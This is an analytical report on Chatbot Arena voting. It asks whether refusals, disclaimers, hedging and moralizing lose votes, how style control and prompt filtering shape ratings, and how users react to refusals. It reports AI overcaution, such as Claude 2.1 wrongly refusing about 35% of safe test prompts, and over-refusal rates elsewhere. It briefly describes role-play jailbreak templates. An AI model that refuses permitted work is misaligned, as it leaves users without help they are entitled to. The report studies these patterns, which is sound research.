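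Anthropic's own tests confirm that Claude 2.1 refused too much. The model card for Claude 3, which the company presented as less prone to needless refusals, reported that Claude 2.1 had wrongly refused about 35% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, close to the figure for Llama 2 with its default instruction. No comparable figure is available for Claude 1, so it is impossible to say how much more cautious Claude 2.1 was, and the comparison between the two versions depends on that difference.

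Style may also have lowered some models' rankings. When LMSYS (2024) first corrected the leaderboard for length and formatting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, while GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. So the uncorrected leaderboard ranked at least two later Claude models too low for reasons that had little to do with refusing. If Claude 2.1 wrote plainer or shorter answers than Claude 1, the same effect may have lowered its ranking.

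The voters' growing pickiness is a less likely cause, because it barely affected the order of the models in Chen and colleagues' data. The share of prompts involving code, mathematics or detailed instructions has also grown since the site opened, according to Chatbot Arena's post on its categories. Claude 1 collected votes from the spring of 2023 onward and Claude 2.1 only from that November, so they faced somewhat different questions. The leaderboard can correct for the strength of a model's opponents, but a single rating doesn't correct for which prompts the model received.

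Given this evidence, refusals are a plausible main cause of Claude's decline, but nobody has shown that they were the main cause. Arena's current leaderboard provides no further evidence because it no longer lists any Claude model older than Claude 3.

### Two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-4, called 0314, with a June version called 0613. Many users complained that the model had got worse, and some blamed stricter safety training. Arena ratings seemed to support these complaints. When LMSYS separated the votes for the two versions in December 2023, the older one was rated 1201 and the newer one 1152.

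The operators were surprised by the size of the gap and offered three possible explanations. The site's users or their prompts might have changed in July, just after the switch. The comparison might be unfair because the older version had never faced the models that joined later. Or people might have actually preferred the older version. The operators did not list refusals, though refusals could be a reason for that preference.

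LMSYS then put the old version back on the site to collect new votes, including direct battles between the two. After about 1,000 votes, the old version was still doing well. By March 2024 it had 33,499 votes and a rating of 1185, against 1158 for its successor, according to the table in Tom's Guide. The gap had shrunk from 49 points to 27. Almost half of it disappeared once both versions faced the same visitors and the same opponents, which suggests that the first two explanations were partly right. The older version was still ahead in November 2026, when Arena ranked it 307th and the newer one 318th.

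Refusals could explain the remaining 27 rating points only if the June version's refusal rate across all prompts was about 11 percentage points higher than the March version's. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that the March version directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions and the June version answered 5% of the same set. OpenAI had made the model more cautious, but this drop of 16 percentage points applies only to sensitive questions. If one in ten arena prompts were sensitive, the June version's overall refusal rate would rise by 1.6 percentage points, and it would lose about 4 rating points.

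GPT-3.5-turbo had a similar update at the same time, and the share of sensitive questions it answered rose from 2% to 8%. Its rating rose from 1106 to 1112. Both models' ratings moved in the direction we would expect if voters penalize refusals, but a 6-point rise could easily be noise. After the next GPT-3.5-turbo update, in November 2023, its rating dropped, which LMSYS called strange and couldn't explain. Updates change many things at once, so we can't tell from ratings alone how much any one change mattered.

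The inaccuracy that Bakshi and colleagues found in the ratings of closely related models also affects all these comparisons between versions. For GPT-4, the direct battles between its versions would be better evidence, particularly if someone sorted them by whether one version had refused.

### A leaderboard without refusals

The operators once built something close to this test into the site. Visitors could choose rankings for particular kinds of battle, such as coding or long conversations. One of these, called "Exclude Refusal", recalculated the ratings without any battle in which either model had refused.

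Chatbot Arena used keyword matching to decide which battles to exclude. This misses refusals with unusual wording and can exclude a story in which a shop assistant says "I can't assist you". It also doesn't distinguish ethical refusals from technical ones, so a model that often says it can't browse the web would benefit from the exclusion as much as one that often declines dangerous requests.

In the public log that Chen and colleagues analyzed, about 5% of battles between unchanged models carried a refusal flag. Each battle has two answers, so that is roughly one answer in 40, close to the 2.7% that Pasch found for ethical refusals with a different method and definition. Removing so few battles can't change an average model's rating much. It removes the battles in which the model refused, where it did badly, and those in which its opponent refused, where it did well, and the two effects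 roughly cancel out. The rating should change only for a model that refuses far more or far less often than its rivals. By the earlier arithmetic, a model that refuses 10% of prompts would gain about 18 points.

Even so, a model's gain in this category wouldn't equal the rating it lost by refusing, because excluding a battle doesn't show how the model would have done had it answered. A model that is bad at law might decline every difficult legal question. Its rating would rise if those battles were excluded, even though answering the questions would have brought it more losses. The gain would be a better estimate for a model that declines only what it could do well. The category also couldn't reward a model for refusing the right things, because it excluded sensible and absurd refusals alike.

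The category was running by the autumn of 2024, when the post describing it came out, but the post doesn't report which models changed rank. Arena's changelog, which starts in July 2025, records many new categories and several retired ones, but doesn't mention changing or removing this one. The category may have been removed before July 2025, or it may still exist unchanged. The company's public statements don't show which.

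The answer may already be public, however. The *Arena Leaderboard Dataset*, released by Arena, contains the full history of its published rankings, with the date and category of each entry. For text models, it includes rankings with and without style control. If "Exclude Refusal" is among the categories, anyone can compare a model's rating there with its overall rating on the same day.

The next step would be to compare those differences with separate measurements of how often each model refuses. One source is Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, which contains 26 models' responses to harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which a model should answer, and to toxic prompts, which it should refuse. Like the arena's category, it has the weakness of identifying refusals by their phrases, but it includes the full responses, so others can grade them again. The released sample has 150 prompts of each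 kind per model. At a refusal rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a very cautious model from a permissive one but too large to rank models with similar rates.

If the models that over-refuse most on such a test also gained most from "Exclude Refusal", that would be much better evidence than any of the four cases here. Llama 2 70B Chat and Tulu 2 would be a good first comparison. If Llama 2 Chat gained 30 points on Tulu 2 with refusals excluded, refusing would account for most of the gap between them. A gain of only 5 would mean that voters objected mainly to something in the answers Llama 2 Chat did give.

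## Do disclaimers, hedging and moralizing lose votes?

Voters may also object to an answer that attempts the task but opens with a warning, sounds unsure or comments on the user's morals. Disclaimers lose votes, though far fewer than refusals do. Answers that admit uncertainty also tend to lose, but that may be partly because some of them are refusals. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of moralizing by itself, and the closest evidence is contradictory.

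### Disclaimers

Pasch's refusal classifier also identified disclaimers. In his example of an ethical disclaimer, a model says it doesn't encourage gambling, then gives the betting formulas the user asked for. For a technical disclaimer, his example is a model saying it can't be sure of Real Madrid's weekend lineup before suggesting a likely one. The win rates below include ties in the denominator.

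| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Expected score | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% | 34–35% (estimate) |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 45.5% | 25% |

Ethical disclaimers had a slightly higher overall win rate than normal answers, but they faced easier opponents. A request that leads one model to add a warning, such as a request for a betting formula, may lead another to refuse, and a warning followed by the formula will usually beat a refusal. For example, if ethical disclaimers won 70% of their battles against refusals, their win rate would rise from 27% to 38% with refusals as only about a quarter of their opponents.

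The 27% win rate for ethical disclaimers should be compared with how often normal answers beat other normal answers. In those battles, one side's win is the other's loss, so wins and losses are equally common. If about 31% of the battles are ties, a normal answer wins 34 to 35% of them. Against normal answers, an ethical disclaimer therefore wins 7 or 8 percentage points less often than another normal answer would, and a technical disclaimer 9 or 10 points less often.

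Pasch's regression gives nearly the same results, 7.3 points for ethical disclaimers and 9.8 for technical ones. The first estimate has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so we can't tell from the data which kind has the larger effect. If ties count as half a win, both kinds lower the expected score by about 0.09 to 0.10 per battle, compared with 0.35 for an ethical refusal.

A model that attached a disclaimer to one in five answers would therefore lose about 14 rating points, while one that refused one in five prompts on ethical grounds would lose about 49. The penalty for disclaimers could still add up for a cautious model, because they appeared in 7% of the answers in Pasch's data, slightly more than both kinds of refusal combined.

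The estimate for ethical disclaimers is the less reliable of the two. Only about 100 of Pasch's 3,500 hand-labeled answers (2.9%) were in this category, and he used 70% of the labeled data for training, so the classifier learned to recognize ethical disclaimers from about 70 examples. The real penalty is larger than the estimate if the classifier mistook some normal answers for disclaimers, and smaller if it mistook some refusals for them.

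### Hedging

Hedging is harder to isolate. Some of the technical disclaimers in Pasch's study are hedges, including the one about the lineup, but an answer can also hedge with just a word like "probably", which he did not measure.

Findeis and colleagues come closer, since their 40 traits include admitting limitations or uncertainty. They report the share of battles in which each trait separated the two answers. That share and the trait's strength together imply a win rate, which the last column gives excluding ties.

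| Trait | Battles in which it separated the answers | Strength | Win rate of the answer that showed it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 7% | −0.05 | 13% |
| Has a more avoidant tone | 11% | −0.07 | 17% |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | 27% | −0.05 | 41% |
| Includes more ethical considerations | 19% | 0.00 | 50% |
| Makes more confident statements | 43% | 0.10 | 62% |

The 7% for refusals was measured, and it matches the figure assumed in the earlier example. Refusing and admitting uncertainty have the same strength because refusals are rare but nearly always lose, while admissions of uncertainty are common but lose only somewhat more often than they win.

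The 41% probably exaggerates the penalty for hedging, because many refusals, such as "I have no access to live market data", also admit a limitation. If every refusal did, removing the refusals would leave 20% of battles, and the more hesitant answer would have won about half of those, so the penalty would disappear. That is an extreme assumption, since a refusal to write a scam email doesn't usually express uncertainty. Pasch's result for technical disclaimers, which he separated from refusals, also suggests that some penalty remains.

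Another problem is that models have good reason to hedge when they don't know the answer. If the opponent knows it and gives it plainly, the opponent deserves to win, and we learn little about hedging from the vote. The AI labeler that Findeis and colleagues used also tended to mark the same answer as both more confident and more factually correct. They checked ten traits against human labels, including confidence but not admitting uncertainty. The two human labelers hardly agreed beyond chance on whether confidence applied to a given pair of answers.

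Ideally, voters would reward a well-calibrated model, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. But LMSYS suggested in 2023, without measuring it, that casual users punish abstention more than subtle errors. If so, voting rewards models for not admitting doubt.

A rough calculation shows how the incentive depends on what voters notice. Suppose a hedge lowers the expected score by 0.10, as Pasch's technical disclaimers do. Suppose a confident mistake that the voter notices lowers it by 0.35, as much as an ethical refusal, and a hedged mistake costs nothing beyond the hedge. Hedging then gains votes only if

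chance of being wrong × chance that the voter notices × 0.35 > 0.10

If voters notice every mistake, a model gains by hedging once its chance of being wrong exceeds 29%. If they notice half, the threshold rises to 57%, and if they notice only a quarter, hedging never helps. These thresholds depend on the 0.35, which is a guess, but whatever its value, a model gains more from sounding sure when voters notice fewer mistakes.

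Voters do seem to notice some mistakes. In Findeis and colleagues' data, the answer labeled more factually correct won about 68% of the decisive votes. But that figure includes obvious errors, and LMSYS's remark was about subtle ones.

### What style control leaves in the ranking

Arena's default leaderboard now corrects for style, so one might expect caveats to have stopped affecting a model's rank. The correction doesn't cover them.

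LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with four features of the answers: length, and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. For each battle, the operators compute the relative difference in each feature:

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) count as nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The operators then normalize the differences so that they can compare the four features, and add them to the formula for the chance of winning. With ratings a and b on the natural-logarithm scale, it becomes

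P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄]))

A program estimates the ratings and the four weights, g₁ to g₄, at the same time. If long answers win more often whichever model writes them, the weight for length accounts for that advantage, so the models' ratings don't include it. The leaderboard ranks models by these corrected ratings.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. On the leaderboard's scale, one normalized unit of extra length corresponds to about 43 rating points, and one unit of extra lists to about 5.

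When LMSYS controlled for all four features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to tenth, while GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled only for length and eight when LMSYS controlled only for formatting. Its plain formatting therefore seems to have lowered its rank more than the length of its answers did.

These changes don't show how Claude's caveats affected its rank, because none of the four features records whether an answer contains a disclaimer, hedges or lectures the user. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as a possible feature but did not include them. If voters mark a model down for its warnings, its style-controlled rating still includes that loss. Style control may even make the loss slightly larger, because a warning adds words, the formula predicts more wins for a longer answer,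 and the model's rating falls if it doesn't get those wins.

Scale AI made a similar choice with its rival arena. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and loading time but not for tone, even though it names tone as something that can sway users.

### Tone

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) added tone and the number of emojis to the style features. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. "Neutral" meant calm and factual, and "negative" meant slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated.

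A positive tone beat a negative one 71% of the time and a neutral one 59% of the time. Neutral beat negative 64% of the time. The win rates in each pairing add up to 100%, so the operators either left out ties or split them. Part of the advantage of a positive tone came from length and formatting. In a model that also included those two factors, the weights for tone ran from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. The model's correction still changed the ranking, with Claude 3.7 rising noticeably and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick falling.

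A scolding answer would probably count as negative, so these results suggest that scolding loses votes. But the classes are too broad to measure moralizing, because a warm, encouraging lecture might count as positive and a polite refusal as neutral. Tone can also get mixed up with quality. The operators' sample negative answer tells the user that they didn't need to specify that Sally is a girl, then gets the riddle about her sisters wrong, so a voter could reject it for its tone or its error.

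Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is due to prompts such as "Roast me", where users prefer a chatbot that joins in to one that deflects. This is plausible, but Arena reports no separate figures for such prompts.

An earlier analysis, LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?*, measured the warmth of answers to help explain why Llama 3 70B was doing about as well with voters as five top models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. LMSYS counted an answer as excited if it contained an exclamation mark, and had GPT-3.5 score answers from 1 to 5 for positivity, friendliness and conversational style. Llama 3 generally scored higher than its opponents.

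All four traits appeared more often in the battles Llama 3 won than in those it lost, but LMSYS called the difference "relatively small", especially for friendliness and positivity. The type of prompt could explain this difference, since Llama 3 did best on brainstorming and creative writing, where a chatty tone is more natural, and worst on tasks such as math and translation. So friendliness may have helped Llama 3 a little, but it's unlikely to be the main reason for its success.

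### Moralizing

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to covering moralizing. It used battles between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o read samples of the paired answers and proposed ways they differed, which the paper calls "vibes". Two smaller models then judged which answer in each pair ranked higher on each vibe. The researchers ran each judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and treated the pair as equal on that vibe if the verdict changed. They used these judgments to predict the votes.

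One of the ten main vibes is whether an answer offers ethical considerations or just gives information. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus commented on ethics much more than Llama 3, and voters tended to prefer answers with less of this commentary. Another vibe, "humility", is about acknowledging limits and uncertainty, but Dunlap and colleagues don't list it among the traits that voters clearly liked or disliked.

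Their result for ethical comment is suggestive but not strong. The ten vibes together predicted about 60% of votes correctly, where guessing would get about half, so no single vibe can explain much. None of the ten measures refusal. An answer that declines for ethical reasons probably ranks high on ethical comment, so voters may have been rejecting the refusal rather than the comment. The vibe also partly identifies the model. If people preferred Llama 3 for a reason that the other nine vibes don't capture, its lack of ethical comment would also appear to win votes.

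Findeis and colleagues found no such preference in battles among a wider range of models. One answer included more ethical considerations than the other in 19% of battles, and that answer won about half the time. Ethical content may still help answers that aren't refusals, because refusals could be lowering the average. If ethical refusals made up 4 of those 19 percentage points and won one time in eight, the remaining answers with more ethical content would have won about 60% of their decisive votes.

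Findeis and colleagues also analyzed two sets of comparisons from outside the arena. In MultiPref, where experts and non-experts compared answers, the answer with more ethical considerations won nearly two thirds of the time. The result was similar in PRISM, a set of conversations about controversial topics. In almost half of the PRISM comparisons, one answer included more ethical considerations than the other. Raters in both sets may have been more receptive to such content than arena visitors, or their prompts may have called for ethical discussion more often.

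The two studies therefore disagree about the arena, and neither measures moralizing itself, because neither checks whether the user asked for the ethical comment. Ethical considerations include both a paragraph on animal suffering in an essay about factory farming and a reminder to be kind at the end of a joke. The user may have wanted the paragraph, but the reminder probably irritates many people. A label that covers both could show no average effect even if voters strongly dislike such reminders.

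To separate them, researchers could take battles in which both answers attempt the task and have people mark whether the user had asked for any ethical comment. A randomized test would be better still, with voters seeing otherwise identical answers with and without one sentence of unrequested advice. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run similar trials on length and formatting, but no arena appears to have tried one on moralizing.

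## Which harmful prompts reach an arena, and which votes count?

In arena logs from 2023, moderation software flagged 3 to 5% of the traffic as possibly harmful, mostly for sexual content. The true share was probably higher, because the software misses a lot of harmful content. The site's code from 2024 replaced flagged messages before they reached any model. Such a filter removes many of the requests that a model would be right to refuse. Arena's current policy doesn't specify whether the site still does this, or whether votes on flagged prompts count.

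### What the software flags

The published shares of flagged content are all based on OpenAI's moderation service, which flags a message if its score in any category passes a cutoff. The shares differ, partly because researchers counted different things.

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations from the operators' website. They counted a conversation as flagged if the service flagged any message in it, including the model's answers. Of the 54,427 flagged conversations, 62% had a flag for sexual content, 39% for harassment, 17% for violence, 7% for hate and 2% for self-harm. A conversation could have several flags.

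Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, reanalyzed the English conversations in this dataset, counting only user messages. The service had flagged 3.65% of these messages overall and 2.58% for sexual content. The harassment flag mostly catches messages that don't insult the chatbot. They checked 223 messages that had a harassment or hate flag but contained none of the hostile phrases on their list. Only 8% were aimed at the model, and most of the others asked it to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke.

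| Data | Period | What was counted | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | Conversations with any flagged message | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English only | April–August 2023 | User messages | 3.65% |
| Requests to Chatbot Arena | April 2023–January 2024 | User requests | 3% |
| 33,000 released battles | April–June 2023 | Tags included, but no total | Not published |
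| 140,000 released battles | April–July 2025 | No moderation tag among the main fields | Not published |

The 3% comes from the site's founding paper, in which LMSYS named the moderation service but not the cutoff.

None of these shares describes battles alone. LMSYS-Chat-1M mixes battles with chats in which the visitor picked the model, and it doesn't mark which is which. That could matter a lot, because people with harmful requests seem to seek out permissive models. Figures from Zheng and colleagues imply that users sent a flagged message in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, an open model without safety training, compared with 5% for GPT-4 and 3% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Some of this difference could be a reaction to the models' answers, since a user who gets one explicit story may ask for another. But Zeng and colleagues found that the share of users' first messages flagged for harassment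 already ranged from 0.2% to 7% depending on the model. In a battle, visitors don't know which models they'll get, so they can't choose a permissive one, and the flagged share may well be lower.

Anyone can count the flagged conversations among the 33,000 battles from 2023, because each battle comes with OpenAI's moderation tags and a second tag from LMSYS's own toxicity classifier, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*. The count would be a minimum, since LMSYS wrote only that it had chosen not to remove *all* the flagged conversations and may have removed some. For the 2025 battles, a researcher would first have to run a classifier over the prompts, because LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists tags for mathematics, creative writing and code but none for moderation.

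### What the software misses

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how many harmful prompts get past such tools. It uses 10,166 opening messages in English, sent in April 2023 to the Vicuna demo, a chat site run by the same group. Software first set aside the messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers read and labeled the rest. They judged 7.18% of the 10,166 messages toxic.

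OpenAI's service caught only 11.7% of the messages that people labeled toxic. About 84% of the messages it flagged were toxic, so it must have flagged about 1% of the total (7.18% × 0.117 / 0.843), roughly a seventh of the share that people found. The flagged shares of 3 to 5% in the table are therefore better read as minimums, and Zheng and colleagues also expected their data to contain more harmful content than the service had found. Multiplying those shares by seven would not give a reliable estimate, because OpenAI has updated the service and those datasets cover other periods.

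Many of the missed messages were jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into dropping its restrictions, often by giving it a role to play. They can be polite and contain nothing offensive. Lin and colleagues counted 1.78% of messages as jailbreaks, and the service caught about one in ten of them. In the larger dataset, Zeng and colleagues searched for common jailbreak phrases and estimated a share of 0.35% after allowing for false matches. A phrase search misses unusual attempts, which probably explains part of the difference. The search found 6,403 matches, but only 2,199 were distinct texts, and one popular template appeared 191 times. Many of these visitors were evidently pasting in ready-made prompts, perhaps to see which models would comply.

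The 2023 service also had no category for illicit activity such as fraud or hacking, only for sex, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. A prompt from the visitor who wants to get into a flatmate's phone would probably have passed.

Pasch used a later version with a category for illicit requests, and among the refused prompts it flagged, illicit requests outnumbered sexual ones about ten to one. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, sexual content dominated. The new category must explain part of this reversal, and models may also refuse illicit requests more often. The reversal is also consistent with the site having stopped most sexual prompts before they reached a battle.

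### What happens to a flagged prompt

An arena can block a harmful prompt, let the models answer it but leave the vote out of the ratings, or count the vote as usual.

At least some flagged prompts reached the models in 2023, since the 33,000 released battles include flagged conversations with both answers and the visitor's vote. LMSYS published a notebook for calculating ratings from these battles and didn't mention excluding the flagged ones in its announcement. This suggests that votes on flagged prompts counted, though LMSYS doesn't say how the live leaderboard treated them.

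By the spring of 2024, the battle page had a filter. The policy that LMSYS (2024) published that year promised open code for the whole platform, including the website itself, so it is possible to follow a prompt through it:

1. The site picked two models, then sent the visitor's message and the latest part of the conversation to OpenAI's service.
2. It blocked the message if OpenAI's own cutoffs flagged it, or if the score for sexual content was above 0.3. If either model was a version of Claude, the limit was 0.2. The site also blocked the message if the service failed to respond three times in a row.
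3. It replaced a blocked message with a standard moderation notice and sent that to both models.
4. The models replied to the notice, and the visitor could vote on the replies.

A blocked prompt could therefore still produce a vote, but on a different question from the one the visitor asked. If these votes stayed in the data, they would mostly be noise. They could also inflate the count of refusals, since a model that receives a violation notice may well apologize and decline to continue.

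In longer conversations, the filter read the earlier messages only from Model A's side, which looks like a programming mistake. As a result, an explicit answer could get the visitor's next message blocked, even a harmless one, but only if the answer came from Model A.

LMSYS discarded some conversations afterward, such as those that mentioned a model's name. Neither the founding paper nor the 2024 policy mentions doing so for flagged prompts. In Pasch's data, many harmful prompts still reached the models and received votes, including hundreds that a later classifier flagged.

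Much less information is available for 2026. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current version of its policy, covers which models it lists, how it picks them for battles and how it shares data. Neither this version nor the one from April covers moderation. The Arena FAQ excludes votes by visitors who know which models they are judging, either because the names have appeared or because they picked the models for a side-by-side chat. It doesn't mention flagged prompts. The company's changelog records no change to moderation from late April to late October. Arena may well restrict what visitors can type, and its terms of use would be the natural place for such rules, but a rule against certain prompts wouldn't by itself determine whether votes on those prompts count.

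Outsiders can't tell from the policy or the FAQ whether a filter still runs on battles, which classifier and cutoffs it uses, how many prompts it stops, or whether votes on flagged prompts enter the ratings. It has also become harder to find out independently. The 2024 policy covered the whole platform's code, but the current one covers only the code for evaluation and ranking, which may not include a prompt filter. LMSYS also planned in 2024 to release 20% of its votes, whereas Arena now promises only "a fraction" of the data. The 140,000 battles released in 2025 are less than 0.2% of the more than 82 million votes Arena now reports.

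The harmful shares in older data may not match today's traffic either. Arena says the battles it has drawn from direct chats since May lean toward coding and longer, harder prompts, which should lower the harmful share. These battles also start later in a conversation, and in the 2023 data, users' later messages were flagged less often than their first ones (3.25% against 4.03%). But users in direct chats choose their model, and some may have chosen one because it was permissive, so the overall harmful share could be higher or lower than before.

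### What filtering does to the votes

A filter that works as intended removes the battles in which refusing is easiest to defend. The refusals that remain are more often mistakes, such as a model declining to explain how to kill a frozen process, and voters are right to punish those. When the refusal penalty is measured from the remaining votes, refusals do badly partly because the filter has removed many of the good ones. In Pasch's data, refusals did lose somewhat less often on flagged prompts than on others, though perhaps only because the opponent refused too.

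Filtering also limits how far harmful prompts can move a rating, simply because fewer of them are left.

Both effects show up in an example with two models that are equally good apart from their refusals. Every share in it is an assumption:

- 5% of prompts are harmful.
- The cautious model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and the permissive model refuses 10%.
- Each model also refuses 1% of the harmless prompts by mistake.
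- The filter blocks only harmful prompts, and blocked prompts produce no votes.

Without a filter, the cautious model refuses

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 5.5%

of all prompts, and the permissive one about 1.5%. As before, each refusal lowers the expected score by 0.35. The table compares this case with a weak filter that catches 12% of harmful prompts, about what OpenAI's service managed on the Vicuna prompts, and a strong one that catches 60%.

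| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the remaining prompts | 5.0% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Prompts refused by the cautious model | 5.5% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| Prompts refused by the permissive model | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Cautious model's rating deficit | 10 points | 9 points | 4 points |
| Over-refusals as a share of the cautious model's refusals | 17% | 19% | 35% |

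The strong filter cuts the penalty for caution by more than half. It also doubles the share of the cautious model's refusals that are mistakes, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the filtered battles would underestimate the model's judgment.

The same limit would apply if voters strongly rewarded safe behavior, because they could do so only in the small share of battles that involve harmful prompts. Suppose one model won every battle on a harmful prompt and an otherwise equal model lost every one. The two would be about 35 points apart with no filter and about 14 points apart with the strong filter.

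The example probably overstates how much a model loses by refusing harmful prompts, because it subtracts the full 0.35 even when the opponent also refuses. However, real filters are best at catching explicit harmful prompts, which cautious models are also most likely to refuse, so a filter may remove more refusals than the table suggests.

The prompts a filter removes depend on its categories. With the 2023 categories, a filter would have removed many explicit sexual requests, where the main issue is often a developer's content rules. It would have kept most requests for help with fraud or with spying on a flatmate, where refusing protects someone else, so a model that declined those would still have lost the votes.

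The 2024 filter was also stricter in battles involving Claude. It blocked a message with a score of 0.25 for sexual content in those battles, but let it through in a battle between GPT-4 and Llama 2 unless OpenAI's own cutoffs caught it. Claude therefore faced fewer borderline sexual prompts than its rivals, and presumably had fewer to refuse. Because the ratings don't correct for which prompts a model receives, this may have raised Claude's rating slightly.

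## Do people outside the arena react to refusals in the same way?

In a battle, a refusal usually appears beside an answer that attempts the task, so it may lose simply because the other answer is more useful. People also dislike refusals in ordinary chats, where there is no rival answer. They rate refusals very low, and with some models they are less likely to write again after one. Yet in polls, large majorities want AI tools barred from many of the things that models refuse to do.

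### Do users write again after a refusal?

*RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary chats. It measures how much a refusal in the model's first reply changes the chance that the user sends another message.

Refusals mostly follow risky prompts, and people who send those tend to leave early whatever the model replies. Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would therefore exaggerate the effect of refusals. With Koala-13B, an open model from 2023, users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev adjusted for differences between the prompts.

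An experiment could answer this question by choosing at random when a model refuses, but it would require deliberately answering dangerous requests. Kireyev instead uses the fact that chat models pick their words partly by chance, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, Vicuna-13B twice received the same request for a violent gangster's speech. It refused once, and that user left. The other time it complied, and the user continued the conversation. If chance alone decides which conversations get refusals, comparing many such cases is as good as running an experiment.

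Kireyev started from 354,127 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a collection from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. He kept those whose first prompt scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation service, a low threshold that removes only clearly harmless requests. Language models then labeled each first reply as a refusal or not, without separating ethical from technical refusals. Kireyev describes the LMSYS conversations as direct chats, but that release, unlike WildChat, also contains unmarked battles, so some of its users may have seen a second model's answer.

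### Comparing like with like

One of Kireyev's methods, matching, pairs each refused conversation with an answered one whose prompt has nearly the same meaning and moderation score, then compares how often the users wrote again. Matching is easy to follow, but it drops every refused prompt that has no close counterpart. Looser matching keeps more prompts but makes worse pairs. Matching on the moderation score alone paired a request for Python code "to destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve.

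His main results therefore come from a doubly robust estimator, which uses every conversation. It makes two predictions from each prompt:

- m, the chance that the user would write again if the model answered
- e, the chance that the model refuses

For each refused conversation, the estimator compares what the user did with m. It then checks m against the answered conversations, where the correct result is known, and subtracts the average error. Prompts that the model was likely to refuse count most in this check, because they best resemble the refused ones. With Y equal to 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not,

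effect of a refusal = average of (Y − m) over refused conversations − weighted average of (Y − m) over answered ones

where each answered conversation has the weight e / (1 − e). The method is called doubly robust because, in a large enough sample, the result is correct if either of the two predictions is.

Kireyev gives the example of a request to GPT-4 Turbo for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin. Ten conversations opened with this exact prompt, and the model refused in nine. For one of the nine, the estimator put the chance that the user would have written again if the model had answered at 29%. The user left, which counts as a loss of 29 percentage points. In the one conversation where the model complied, the predicted chance was 37%, and that user left too. This suggests that the predictions are too high for such prompts, so this conversation lowers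 the estimated loss. Over all 36,410 conversations with this model, the average loss was 13.4 percentage points.

### Seven losses and six unclear results

Kireyev could measure 13 cases precisely, each consisting of one model on one set of conversations. The last column of the table follows from figures in his check for labeling errors. WildChat appears both as a general sample and as a larger sample of only risky prompts.

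| Model | Conversations | Change in share writing again, in points (95% interval) | Share expected to write again after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 27% |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 31% |
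| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 18% |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 30% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | 15% |
| Koala-13B | LMSYS | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | 1–2% |
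| Llama-13B (no assistant training) | LMSYS | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | 7–8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | 25% |

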